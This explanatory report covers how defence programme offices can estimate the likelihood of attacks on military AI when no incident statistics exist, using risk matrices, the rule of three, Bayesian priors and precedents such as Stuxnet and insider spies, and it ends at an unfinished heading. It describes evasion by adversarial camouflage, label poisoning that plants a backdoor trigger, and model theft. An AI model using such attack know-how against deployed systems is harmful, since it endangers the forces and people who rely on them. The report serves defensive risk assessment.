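# Estimating how likely attacks on military AI are when there are no incident statistics

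## What a likelihood estimate is used for and what it consists of

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find vehicles in images, sort intelligence reports, plan deliveries and steer unmanned aircraft. Opponents can attack these systems, and the people who buy and test them must decide which attacks to prepare for. They base that decision partly on a likelihood estimate, which is a judgment of how probable it is that an opponent will try a certain attack within a stated period and succeed. Engineers can estimate how likely a pump or a hard disk is to fail by counting past failures, but there are almost no public records of attacks on military AI to count. The estimate therefore has to rely on substitutes, such as past cyber campaigns, intelligence about opponents, test results and expert opinion.

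Programmes need the estimate because they cannot test everything. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of an expert committee's study for the US Air Force, acknowledges that Air Force testing cannot cover every possible cyber breach of an AI model. Test ranges, money and red teams (people who play the attacker) are all limited. A programme office therefore ranks attacks by likelihood and consequence and works down the list until the budget runs out. If it rates an attack too high, it uses test days on something that never comes, and if it rates one too low, the system goes into the field untested against it.

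A rough guess is enough to rank two attacks if they do the same damage and one is a hundred times as likely as the other. Ranking them takes a more precise estimate when the likelier attack does little harm and the less likely one does a lot, because the order then depends on how much less likely the second one is.

### The systems and the attacks on them

The US Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) defines an AI system as software on physical hardware that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning or communication. This covers both an office program that summarises reports and a detector on board a drone. Most of these systems rely on a model, a program that has learned its task from examples, and this exposes them to attacks that ordinary software does not face.

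In an evasion attack, an opponent alters the input to a deployed model to make it err. For example, a crew might lay a printed pattern over a parked aircraft so that a model fails to detect it in satellite images. Researchers are working on such patterns. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) is about moving patterns from digital images to real objects, and *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) is about the limits that printing ink places on patterns seen from almost directly above.

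A poisoning attack happens earlier, during training. The opponent corrupts the training data or the labels that identify what each example shows. Suppose a navy trains a ship classifier partly on public photographs, and an opponent has planted pictures among them in which a certain deck marking appears only on fishing boats. The classifier may later mistake warships with that marking for fishing boats. This kind of poisoning is called a backdoor, and the model behaves normally until the trigger, in this case the marking, appears. The National Academies committee calls testing against all possible triggers intractable.

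Model theft means copying a model or building a close substitute for it. An opponent who recovers a crashed drone might read the model out of its memory, or feed the model thousands of images and train a second model on its outputs. The theft does no immediate damage to the mission, but it lets the opponent practice evasion attacks on the copy.

The likelihood of an attack depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack is designed with full knowledge of the target model, and a black-box attack is designed without access to it. The National Academies committee found that attacks needing unimpeded access to the model are unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with their usual protections. But it cautioned that an attack built on a more accessible model sometimes works on the protected one too. It also judged that ordinary threats, such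 as software flaws, insiders and network intrusions, frequently outweigh the new AI-specific ones. These findings are likelihood estimates, but they are expressed in words and not backed by figures or incident counts, so a programme that wants to rank possible attacks on its own systems needs more precise estimates.

### Attempt and success

The likelihood of an attack has two parts. The attempt probability is the chance that an opponent tries the attack within a stated period and situation. The success probability is the chance that the attack achieves its effect, given that the opponent tries it. Multiplying them gives the likelihood:

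likelihood = attempt probability × success probability

The same split appears in the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2012), which came out of a task force in which the Defense Department was a partner. Assessors judge the likelihood that somebody will initiate the attack and the likelihood that the attack, once under way, does harm, then combine the two. For the first step they look at the opponent's intent, capability and targeting. NIST also ties that step to a time frame, such as the next six months or the period up to a project milestone. Without a time frame the number means little, because the chance of an attempt can differ greatly between a quiet year and the first month of a war. Where an attempt is almost certain within the period, NIST lets assessors consider how often it will happen instead.

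Estimating whether an opponent will attempt an attack and whether the attempt will succeed calls for different evidence, and usually for different people. Engineers can measure the chance of success, at least partly, by attacking their own system, but the attempt depends on the opponent's decision. In *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, Bryant (2025) calls that decision "a question best addressed by intelligence experts" and estimates only the chance of success once the opponent has decided to attack. He compares this to the chance that a weapon hits an aircraft, a standard quantity in survivability work.

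This is a sensible division of labour, but it leaves a gap that is easy to forget. A success probability on its own describes a world in which every attack is certain to come. If the intelligence staff never supply the other half, and the programme ranks its attacks anyway, it has in effect set every attempt probability to 100%. (The halves also affect each other, because opponents prefer attacks that work.)

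### Why "medium" can be neither multiplied nor checked

Most programmes use a risk matrix instead of writing down probabilities. In the version that DoD (2023) recommends in its risk guide for acquisition programmes, assessors rate the likelihood and the consequence of each risk on separate scales from 1 to 5. The two levels determine a cell in a five-by-five grid, and the cell's colour marks the risk as low, moderate or high. Likelihood level 1, "not likely", covers probabilities from just above 1% to 20%, and each further level covers about another twenty points, up to 99%. On the performance scale for consequence, level 1 means minimal effects and level 5 means, among other things, that the system cannot meet its mission objectives.

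The matrix is quick to use, and a group can read it at a glance. But its levels are ordinal, so they show order but not distance. Level 4 is higher than level 2, but not necessarily twice as high. In the acquisition guide, DoD warns against scores such as 2.4 because they suggest more precision than the assessment has.

Multiplying NIST's likelihood scores as if they were probabilities can give results that disagree with NIST's own table for combining them. "Moderate" covers scores from 21 to 79, and an attack with a moderate chance of being initiated and a moderate chance of causing harm is rated moderate overall. If the scores are read as percentages, the product could be anywhere from about 4% (0.21 × 0.21) to about 62% (0.79 × 0.79). An attack that is "very high" on initiation and "low" on harm is also rated moderate, although the product would be between about 5% and 20%, which is the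 "low" band. NIST states in a footnote that these are likelihood scores and not likelihoods in the strict sense, so the table is a convention for sorting attacks and should not be expected to follow the rules of probability.

People still do arithmetic on such scores. DoD's *Defense AI Guide on Risk*, a voluntary guide for AI projects, has assessors read a number from a similar matrix for each risk and add up the numbers in each category. Where one AI system depends on another, they multiply the sum by the strength of the dependency, so a category score of 7 and a dependency of 30% yield 2.1. In another example, a safeguard moves a risk with extreme consequences from "likely" to "very unlikely", and its score drops from 12 to 4. The score falls to a third, but the likelihood could fall from 51% to 20%, or from 80% to almost nothing, because the guide defines "likely" as roughly 51% to 80%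 and "very unlikely" as 0% to 20%.

The other defect is that no result can show that a rating of "medium" was wrong. Bryant points out that if assessors rate the chance of a successful attack in a cyber test as "moderate", they cannot learn from the test how accurate they were, whether the attack works or fails. In his example, also about a drone, an expert estimates a 7% chance of taking over the ground station through a conventional attack on a classified network. One test cannot refute that estimate either, but over many predictions, attacks rated at 7% should succeed about seven times in a hundred. If they succeed forty times in a hundred, the assessors were wrong. A matrix with percentage bands allows a weaker check of the same kind, and the check is very weak when the bottom band stretches from 1% to 20%.

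Numerical estimates also let analysts combine likelihood and consequence into one figure, the expected mission loss. For example, a 10% chance of losing half the capability is an expected loss of 5%. In its acquisition guide, DoD accepts measured mission loss in place of matrix scores and does a similar calculation in dollars. A risk with a 40% likelihood and a cost of $36 million has an expected cost of $14.4 million, or $12.4 million after subtracting the $2 million spent to reduce it. A risk with a 70% likelihood and a cost of $10 million is more likely but has an expected cost of only $7 million.

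An average of this sort is 5% for both a 50% chance of losing a tenth of the capability and a 5% chance of losing all of it, though few commanders would treat the two alike. In its acquisition guide, DoD partly allows for this by advising that a risk to a key performance requirement should normally come first even if its expected return is lower.

### What the Defense Department's AI guide supplies

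DoD's tailoring guide of July 2025 is the closest thing a programme office has to official likelihoods for AI attacks. It lists threats for each stage of an AI system's life and maps them to security controls, which are safeguards such as access limits, logging and integrity checks. The department's chief information office compiled the lists from interviews with specialists, its own analysis and, to a large extent, MITRE ATLAS.

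ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI, kept by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE framework that matches threats to controls, describes ATLAS as a knowledge base built on observed attacks and on demonstrations by red teams and security researchers. An entry therefore shows that somebody has carried out or demonstrated a technique, but not how often opponents use it.

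The July 2025 guide gives no attack frequencies or likelihoods. For systems in use, it lists 23 threats, including evasion, model extraction, model replication and denial of service, with one shared set of mitigations for all of them. Risk assessment is itself one of the recommended controls, so the programme has to estimate likelihood itself. DoD acknowledges this and calls the appendix with the lists a "reasonable starting point". The lists are useful for checking that nobody has overlooked a threat such as poisoning, but an office with only one week on the test range cannot use them to decide whether to test for poisoning or camouflage.

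For accidents and natural events, NIST's older manual gives each of its five likelihood levels a yearly rate. "Moderate" means one to ten times a year, for example, and "very low" means less than once in ten years. For attacks, it describes the same levels only with phrases such as "somewhat likely".

### An example: vehicles in drone video

All the methods below use one example, and every number in it is fictitious. An army flies thirty drones along a contested border for a year. The drones send video to a ground station, where crews steer them and a model marks the vehicles it finds so that analysts know where to look. The opponent is a neighbouring state with regular armed forces and a competent intelligence service. It has three ways to make the model miss vehicles.

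An attacker could recruit someone at the contractor that labels the training images. That person would leave one type of missile launcher unlabelled, and the model would learn to ignore it. The attacker could also put patterned camouflage on the vehicles, or break into the ground station by ordinary hacking and delete the model's marks before the analysts see them. The hacking would take no knowledge of machine learning.

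Before it has gathered any evidence, the programme office might write down first guesses like these, for the year as a whole:

| Attack path | Attempt probability | Success probability | Likelihood | Capability lost if it succeeds | Expected mission loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned labels | 5% | 40% | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Patterned camouflage | 60% | 20% | 12% | 25% | 3% |
| Ground-station intrusion | 50% | 10% | 5% | 80% | 4% |

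Of the three attacks, poisoned labels rank first and the intrusion last by success probability alone, but ranking them by expected mission loss reverses the order. The acquisition matrix puts all three at likelihood level 1, so its likelihood axis does not distinguish them.

The ranking also depends on the least certain column. The programme's engineers cannot determine whether the chance that the opponent tries to recruit a labeller is 5% or 25%, yet using the higher figure raises the expected loss from poisoned labels from 1% to 5% and moves that attack from the bottom of the list to the top.

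### What makes an estimate defensible

Since nobody can look up the true values, the office needs another standard for its numbers. An estimate is defensible if its reasons are on record, others can repeat it, and evidence could show it to be wrong. NIST already asks assessors to spell out their method and give a rationale for each value, so that different experts can reach the same result from the same data and later assessments can be compared with earlier ones. This meets the first two conditions but not the third, because experts can follow a written procedure faithfully and still agree on a number that has nothing to do with what opponents do.

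Three questions apply to every method of estimation: what it measures, how well it has done on past cases where the answer later became known, and what could prove its estimate wrong. For example, a laboratory test of camouflage measures success against one model under certain conditions, but not whether the opponent has a suitable printer or wants to use it.

In the drone example, the office can answer the last question fairly well for the 20% success probability of camouflage by painting some vehicles, flying over them and counting how many the model misses. It can't run a similar trial for the 5% chance of an attempted attack on the labels, and a year in which nobody notices anything would be nearly as consistent with a 25% chance as with 5%.

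## What an empty incident record can and cannot show

An incident record lists only the attacks that somebody noticed and reported. The public record for military AI is almost empty, but one year without a recorded attack is weak evidence that attacks are rare. For the drone programme's labels, a year without an attempted attack is only about 1.3 times as likely if the yearly chance of an attempt is 5% as it is if the chance is 25% (95% against 75%). Ten such years would be about 11 times as likely at the lower figure, but the army has flown the drones for only one year. Both ratios also assume that the programme office would notice every attempt.

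### Why so few attacks are on record

Much military AI is new. In March 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked industry for ways to probe battlefield AI for weaknesses, in a project called SABER. The project covered ground and air vehicles that could enter service one to three years later, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025). Use has grown quickly since then. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans to give millions of service members, civilian staff and contractors a generative AI tool, and May 2026 agreements under which eight companies are to run their models on classified networks. This growth adds exposure mostly for general-purpose models, so the drone programme can learn little from it about vehicle detectors.

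If incidents do occur, secrecy keeps some of them out of the public record. An army that announced that a camouflage pattern had fooled its drones would be telling its opponent which pattern to use more. A programme office with the right clearances may find a fuller record than the public one, and should count incidents from that record instead.

Attacks on a model can also look like ordinary model error. A detector misses vehicles every day because of dust, shadow or an odd angle. When it misses one under netting patterned to defeat the detector, the analyst sees the same unmarked image as in an ordinary miss. To discover the attack, someone has to find the vehicle by other means and then suspect that the netting caused the miss.

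Ordinary hacking leaves more traces, but operators overlook those too. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers tests run from 2012 to 2017 on weapon systems under development. The test teams used fairly simple tools to take control of systems and mostly went unnoticed. According to Lawfare's *Summary* of the audit, one team worked undetected for several weeks, even after it deliberately made its activity conspicuous. WRAL reports that in another case the intrusion alarm did detect the testers, but it was always red and the operators had stopped reacting to it. The tests are old and detection may have improved since, but they are a reason not to assume that a network with no recorded intrusions has had none.

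Finally, an opponent may be saving a method for war. Using a camouflage pattern exposes it, because the defender can photograph the vehicle, add the pictures to the training data and field a model that recognises the pattern. A state with a working pattern does better to keep it in storage until a few days of surprise would be very valuable. Its peacetime record then looks the same as that of a state without one.

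### Who has to report an attack

No general US rule requires attacks on military AI to be reported. The law firm Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (May 2026) notes that no federal programme comprehensively monitors AI incidents. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires DoD to write a security policy for its AI that covers data poisoning and unauthorised access, but the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) mentions no incident reporting programme in its summary of the act.

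The May 2026 draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would set up a central DoD programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with prompt reporting and protection for people who report in good faith. DoD would send Congress a yearly unclassified report, possibly with a classified annex, from 2027 to 2031. Cooper and Burke (2026) record in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate had only its Armed Services Committee's version.

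Even if the programme in the May draft were created, its yearly count would not be an attack rate. The draft defines an incident by its effect, such as unintended harm or a material drop in mission performance, so a poisoned model and a badly trained one would count toward the same total. It sorts incidents by whether the response has to be local, programme-wide or department-wide, not by cause. It also provides for counting reports but not systems in use, and nobody can calculate a rate without both.

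Two Senate bills come closer to counting attacks. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* covers incidents such as theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and poisoning of training data. The other, which Vincent describes, would require contractors with AI deals worth $100 million or more to report security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours. It probably wouldn't cover the firm that labels the drone programme's images. A civilian counterpart, the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would make reporting voluntary.

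A duty to report doesn't guarantee usable data either. DoD has a system for reporting ordinary cyber incidents, but in 2022 GAO found that its entries were often incomplete, partly because DoD had not made any organisation responsible for proper reporting. According to Nextgov's *DOD Must Enhance Cyber Incident Reporting and Sharing, Watchdog Says* (2022), 91% of the reports lacked the date of discovery and 68% did not record how the attacker got in. An analyst counting intrusions that came through contractors would therefore have had to discard about two-thirds of the reports.

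Public information about military AI incidents comes mainly from the press. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that sorts news stories about AI into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. OECD's *US Army Tests AI Systems to Manage Battlefield Data Overload in Europe* (2026) is a hazard entry about a system used in an exercise that has harmed nobody. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025) is an incident entry that attributes the harm to malfunction. Neither entry records an attack on a model. Some attacks on commercial AI have been recorded, but efforts to collect reports are struggling there too. The founder of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, wrote in 2026 that the effort is probably at an impasse unless companies' legal and engineering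 departments work together more closely.

### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple method for records with no events in them. Suppose that each of n independent trials carries the same chance p of an attack. The chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so for small p, p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

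Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for n above 30. A surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a certain complication can rule out a risk above about 3% with 95% confidence, but cannot call the operation safe. The 95% means that if the true risk were above that bound, 100 operations without the complication would happen less than one time in twenty.

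For systems in continuous use, system-years take the place of trials. Twenty systems in use for three years make 60 system-years, and if nobody attacked any of them, the bound is 3/60, or 0.05 attacks per system-year. Across the twenty systems, that is an average of one attack a year, which is barely compatible with three years without any.

An empty record can still refute a high estimate. Had an expert predicted one attack per system-year, 60 clean system-years with good detection would have shown the expert to be badly wrong. (Time has also refuted some answers to a 2005 survey on weapons of mass destruction: at least one respondent was certain of a nuclear attack within ten years, and none of the attacks in the survey had happened when Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, looked back at it.)

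The bound is valid only if the trials are counted correctly. Thirty drones in use for a year give 30 system-years of exposure to camouflage, since each drone flies over different vehicles. But all thirty run the same model, trained on labels from the same contractor, so for poisoned labels the fleet's whole year counts as one trial. With n = 1 the approximation fails and the exact bound is 95%, so a year without incidents rules out only an attack that was almost certain to happen.

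### Attacks that nobody notices

The calculation so far assumes that every attack is recorded. If operators notice and report only one in ten, the 60 system-years provide as much information as 6 system-years of perfect observation. The bound rises to 3/6, or 0.5 attacks per system-year, which is ten a year for the fleet. At that rate, there would be thirty attacks over three years. Operators would report three of them on average, with a 5% chance of reporting none.

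An empty record is even less informative about attempts, because a failed attempt may leave no trace. If camouflage works one time in five and only successes can be noticed, the 60 system-years are equivalent to 12, even if operators notice every success. The upper bound would then be 0.25 attempts per system-year. If operators noticed only one success in ten, the bound would be 2.5.

The detection rate is therefore worth measuring, and a red team can do so by launching unannounced attacks and counting how many operators report. Such trials are usually small, however. If operators report two of twenty attacks, the best estimate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Using the two ends of that interval in the calculation gives upper limits of about 4 and 0.16 attacks per system-year. If operators report none of the twenty, the detection rate could be zero, in which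 case an empty record sets no upper limit on the attack rate.

### Starting from a prior

Some offices want a best estimate as well as an upper bound. Bayesian statistics provides a best estimate by combining the data with a prior, which expresses what the analyst believed before seeing the data. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) describes the method as a way to update expert beliefs where data are sparse, as they are for terrorism.

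For attack counts, the usual choice is a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each number of attacks when they arrive independently at a constant rate. The convenient prior for that rate is a gamma distribution with two parameters, a and b. It works roughly as if the analyst had already seen a attacks in b system-years. After k reported attacks in T system-years, with a detection rate d, the new mean is:

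mean rate = (a + k) / (b + d × T)

Two common priors are meant to add little information. The Jeffreys prior has a = 0.5 and b = 0, and a flat prior, which treats all rates alike, has a = 1 and b = 0. With no attacks in 60 system-years and perfect detection, the Jeffreys prior gives a mean of 0.5/60, about 0.008 attacks per system-year, and the flat prior gives 1/60, about 0.017. The second estimate is double the first on the same data because k is zero, so the numerator comes entirely from the prior.

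| Share of attacks noticed and reported | Effective system-years | 95% upper bound | Mean, Jeffreys prior | Mean, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The detection rate matters even more than the choice between these two priors. The means in the table range from 0.008 to 1.7, a factor of about 200, even though they are all based on the same empty record.

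Suppose instead that an analyst starts with an estimate of 0.2 attacks per system-year, based on intelligence, and gives it the weight of ten system-years of data (a = 2, b = 10). With perfect detection, the clean record lowers the mean to 2/70, about 0.03. If one attack in ten is noticed, the mean falls only to 2/16, about 0.13, which is not far from the starting estimate.

A single incident report would change the range of plausible attack rates less than one might expect. Cook calculates in *First time seeing a rare event* that one event in N trials moves the approximate 95% interval from between 0 and 3/N to between 0.1/N and 4.7/N. For 60 system-years with perfect detection, the upper end would rise from 0.05 to about 0.08. The mean under the Jeffreys prior would triple, from 0.008 to 0.025. An office that reported only the mean would appear to have found a much higher threat, even though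 most of the increase comes from how little it knew before.

### War and new model versions

O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out that the rule of three holds only if the trials are independent and the probability is constant. An outbreak of war changes the probability of an attack. The National Research Council argued that historical data will rarely yield valid rates for terrorist attacks either, because attackers watch the defences and the political situation, and the frequency of attacks changes with both. The same review cites JASON, a group of scientists that advises DoD, which held that nobody can validate a predictive model of rare events that have never happened.

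In the drone example, a perfectly observed year of peace with no cases would put the ceiling for camouflage at 3/30, or 0.1 per system-year. That ceiling applies only to peacetime, because the opponent may be saving its patterns for the first month of a war. At the peacetime rate, the expected number of cases across the thirty drones in that month would be at most 0.25, but the peacetime record cannot rule out ten cases or a hundred. The office should treat the wartime rate as a separate unknown, for which it has zero system-years of data.

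Military AI has had some wartime exposure. Wired-Gov's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026) discusses the use of AI in US air strikes against Iran, where the US military reportedly hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. To estimate an attack rate from this, an analyst would need to know which systems ran, for how long, and what their operators could have noticed, none of which can be worked out from the number of targets struck.

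A new model version can also change the rate, mainly by changing the chance that an attack succeeds. Retraining may remove a weakness to one pattern and create a weakness to another, and new training data give attackers another opportunity for poisoning. If the twenty systems received a new model every six months, their 60 system-years would be split among six versions with 10 system-years each, and the bound for each version would be 0.3 instead of 0.05. The House draft of May 2026 would speed up model changes, since it calls for rapid deployment of AI models and rapid revalidation of systems that influence the use of force.

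Whether the office may pool the incident records of different model versions depends on the attack. Breaking into the ground station to delete the model's marks works much the same whichever version made them, so pooling is reasonable as long as the station's own software stays the same. For camouflage, the office would first have to show that old patterns work about as well against the new model as against the old one.

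The drone programme could enter something like this in its risk file. In 30 system-years of peacetime flying with the current model, nobody reported patterned camouflage. Assuming that crews notice and report one case in ten, the 95% upper bound is one case per system-year, or thirty a year for the fleet. A reader who assumes that crews notice and report half of cases would get 0.2 per system-year, or six a year. Both bounds are consistent with the office's first guess of a 60% chance that the opponent tries camouflage within the year, and would also be consistent with a guess of 6%.

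## Borrowing rates from past cyber campaigns and other precedents

The drone programme's own record does little to narrow the attempt probabilities, so the office may turn to attacks on other targets. States have sabotaged factories, recruited spies and blinded radars, and criminals have fooled commercial face recognition. The office can borrow a base rate from such cases, meaning how often an event has happened among comparable cases over a known period. The cases it chooses as comparable are called the reference class.

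To borrow a rate, the office first chooses a reference class. It then counts the cases and the exposure, meaning how many systems, people or conflicts the event could have happened in, and for how long. Next, it adjusts the resulting rate for known differences between the class and its own system. Finally, it widens the range around the rate to allow for errors in the count and the adjustment.

Suppose the office knows of four intrusions in 200 system-years at other armies' ground stations, which is 0.02 per system-year. It thinks its own station is three times as attractive a target, so it raises the rate to 0.06. It believes the count could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction and the adjustment by a factor of 10. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 30, but if the errors are independent, they are unlikely to be at their worst together. The usual method is to combine their logarithms:

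√((ln 3)² + (ln 10)²) ≈ 2.55, and e^2.55 ≈ 13

The range then runs from 0.06/13 to 0.06 × 13, or about 0.005 to 0.8 intrusions per system-year. If that is too wide to help with a decision, the office needs a better reference class, because more careful arithmetic will not narrow the range.

### What makes a past attack comparable

A past attack is a good guide to a future one if the attacker, the aim, the access, the cost and the chance of discovery are about the same. Attackers differ in their aims and budgets, so the rate at which fraudsters attack is weak evidence of how often an army would. The aim matters even when the attacker is the same. An intelligence service that breaks into a contractor to copy training images has no reason to change the labels, and may avoid doing so because it could expose the break-in.

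Access means what the attacker has to reach first. Painting a vehicle requires no access to the drone programme, whereas deleting marks requires access to the ground station. Cost includes what the attacker loses if the attempt fails, such as an agent or a method that works only once. The chance of discovery affects both whether an attacker is willing to try and whether analysts hear of the case.

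Few precedents pass all five tests. If a case fails one test and the office has some evidence of how much the difference matters, the office can adjust the rate. A case that fails three or four shows only that such an event is possible. The office should write down its reference classes before it calculates anything, because it is easy to find a class that produces the number somebody wanted.

### State cyber operations

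Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, and most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It sent normal readings to the operators while the centrifuges malfunctioned, so the losses looked like ordinary breakdowns. Researchers discovered it in 2010 and later found an early version that was circulating by 2007.

In the SolarWinds operation, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates to a widely used network management program. Customers began installing the updates in the spring of 2020, and the security firm FireEye exposed the operation that December, after the intruders had stolen from the firm. In the Viasat attack, Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe on February 24, 2022, about an hour before its troops invaded.

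Of the three, Viasat is closest to the ground-station intrusion in the drone example, because a state used ordinary hacking to attack a neighbour's military communications. But the attack was obvious as soon as the modems stopped working, while analysts may blame a poor model for missing marks on a video. Stuxnet is a better match in that it was not immediately recognised as an attack, though its makers spent years targeting one plant that mattered enormously to them. SolarWinds resembles an attack through a supplier, except that the intruders were stealing information.

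SolarWinds also shows how much an attack rate depends on what counts as a case. About 18,000 customers installed the backdoor, but US officials counted only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies that the intruders then exploited. A customer with the backdoor therefore had about a 0.6% chance of being exploited. The chance was much higher for a federal agency because the intruders chose whom to exploit.

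Catalogues of cyber campaigns list attacks but not the number of systems exposed to them. ATT&CK, a sister catalogue to ATLAS, covers ordinary hacking. *AutoSUT* (2026), a study of how well such catalogues help testers imitate attackers, counts 52 campaigns in ATT&CK's section on enterprise networks and 8 in its section on industrial control systems. These counts don't show which kind of network is safer, because ATT&CK does not record how many of each were in use or who was monitoring them.

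The office can get around the missing exposure data by counting conflicts instead of networks. Suppose it finds five comparable border conflicts, and in three of them one side tried to break into the other's command links within a year. With a flat prior, the estimate for the next conflict is (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 57%, with a 90% interval from 27% to 85%. This is consistent with the office's first guess of 50%, but it applies to a whole country. If the country has four military ground stations and the opponent picks one at random, the probability for each is 14%. The interval also doesn't account for doubt about whether the five conflicts are comparable.

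### Spies and other insiders

The best worked example of a borrowed rate is Bryant's estimate of the chance that one of a drone system's operators works for the opponent. The estimate is one step in an attack tree (a diagram of the steps and alternatives that lead to an attack). He starts from 83 confirmed cases of insiders taking information from DoD between 1985 and 2017. The military and civilian workforce shrank from about 3.1 million to 2.1 million in that time, and he calculates that about one person in a million is such an insider. He then assumes that nine out of ten spies are never caught, which raises the figure to one in 100,000. This gives a probability of 0.002 for 200 operators and 0.0005 for the 50 people with access to the encryption keys.

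Bryant shows every step of his estimate, so others can check it. The 83 cases over 32 years are about 2.6 a year in a workforce that averaged roughly 2.6 million, so one in a million is the rate per person per year. Bryant enters it in the tree as a probability within a single attack, with no time period. Over a service life of twenty years, the same 200 operators would give about 0.4%. His tree is also supposed to start after the opponent has decided to attack by this route. An intelligence service that has decided to do so will look for a recruit, and its chance of finding one may be far higher than the average rate for the whole workforce suggests.

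Spies who stay in place for years raise a related problem. The chance that a spy is already there when the opponent needs one depends on how many are active at a time, which is the yearly number of new spies multiplied by the average length of their careers. If spies last four years on average, 0.002 new spies per year means an average of 0.008 active at a time.

*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) drew its 83 cases only from public information. It included only people who were arrested after November 19, 1985, and had pleaded guilty or been convicted by the end of 2017. All 83 had removed DoD material without permission, so the count covers theft but not sabotage.

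Insiders do commit sabotage. DCSA's *NAESOC Complete Case Study baseball cards*, a set of training cases from the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency, describes an IT worker, later fired, who pleaded guilty to intentionally damaging a company's computers. The company struggled with the consequences for three months. That kind of sabotage is obvious, but a labeller who skips missile launchers in training data succeeds only if nobody notices, so a count of known saboteurs would include few such labellers.

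The tenfold allowance is an assumption, which Bryant describes as a worst case. Spies can escape notice for years. John Walker betrayed the US Navy for 20 years, according to Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, and 11 of the perpetrators in the study by Jaros and colleagues were active for more than ten years. But we can't infer how many spies were never caught from the careers of those who were. The start date matters little by comparison. It excludes Walker and some of the other spies arrested in 1985, a record year, but adding all 11 people arrested that year would raise the count by only 13%.

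In the drone example, if 40 people at the contractor label images, the adjusted rate gives a 40 in 100,000 chance, or 0.04% a year, that one of them is working for an opponent. The office first guessed a 2% likelihood that the poisoning is tried and succeeds. That requires at least a 2% chance that a labeller cooperates, which is fifty times the chance from the adjusted rate.

Some of the gap reflects real differences. The workforce in the calculation includes cooks and mechanics, whom few foreign services would bother to recruit, while the labellers all handle data that the opponent would like to corrupt. On the other hand, 47 of the 83 had volunteered and recipients had approached only 24, so a rate for recruited insiders alone would be lower. Only 12 of the 83 worked for federal contractors when they began, and Bryant's workforce figure doesn't include contractors. If the office allows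 a factor of 50 in either direction, the range is roughly 0.001% to 2%, and the office's first guess is at the top of it.

### Radar countermeasures and camouflage

Camouflage and other ways of defeating sensors are much older than machine learning. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, looks back to the Second World War, when both sides kept developing radio and radar systems and devices to counter them. The RAND team draws a lesson about how quickly a force noticed that the enemy had defeated a device, withdrew it and issued a replacement.

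For AI, the team estimates that developing a software fix or a new procedure would take days to weeks, training personnel would take weeks, and installing an update would take only hours. The time to notice the attack is the hardest to predict, because it depends on luck, how often people spot-check the results, or statistical alerts. Once the defender has found an attack, updating the model against that example is often trivial.

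In a war between capable states, the probability that an opponent will try some kind of countermeasure is close to 100%, so it is more useful to estimate how long each one works. For example, an opponent might introduce three new camouflage patterns in a year, each of which works until the army has noticed it and retrained the model. If noticing takes eight weeks and retraining two, the model will miss vehicles with new patterns for 30 weeks of the year, or 58%. Regular spot checks that cut the first delay to one week would reduce the total to nine weeks, or 17%, a benefit that can't be seen from the attempt probability alone.

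Radar is a good precedent because the attacker is a state at war that wants to hide things and needs no access to the defender's network. Attacks on radar were easier to discover, though, since operators could see their screens fill with false echoes when bombers dropped strips of metal foil. States also hold methods back even during a war. Britain had the foil ready in 1942 but did not use it until July 1943, partly because it feared Germany would copy it.

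The comparison is weakest on cost. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to DoD than academic research implies, because they demand a lot of knowledge and there are often cheaper, more practical and more effective ways to hide something. An army that already has nets and smoke may never print a pattern to fool a model. The office should therefore estimate both the chance that the opponent tries to hide its vehicles during a war and the chance that, if it does, it designs patterns against a model. If the first is 95% and the second is 20%, the chance of that particular attack is 19%.

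### Recorded attacks on commercial AI

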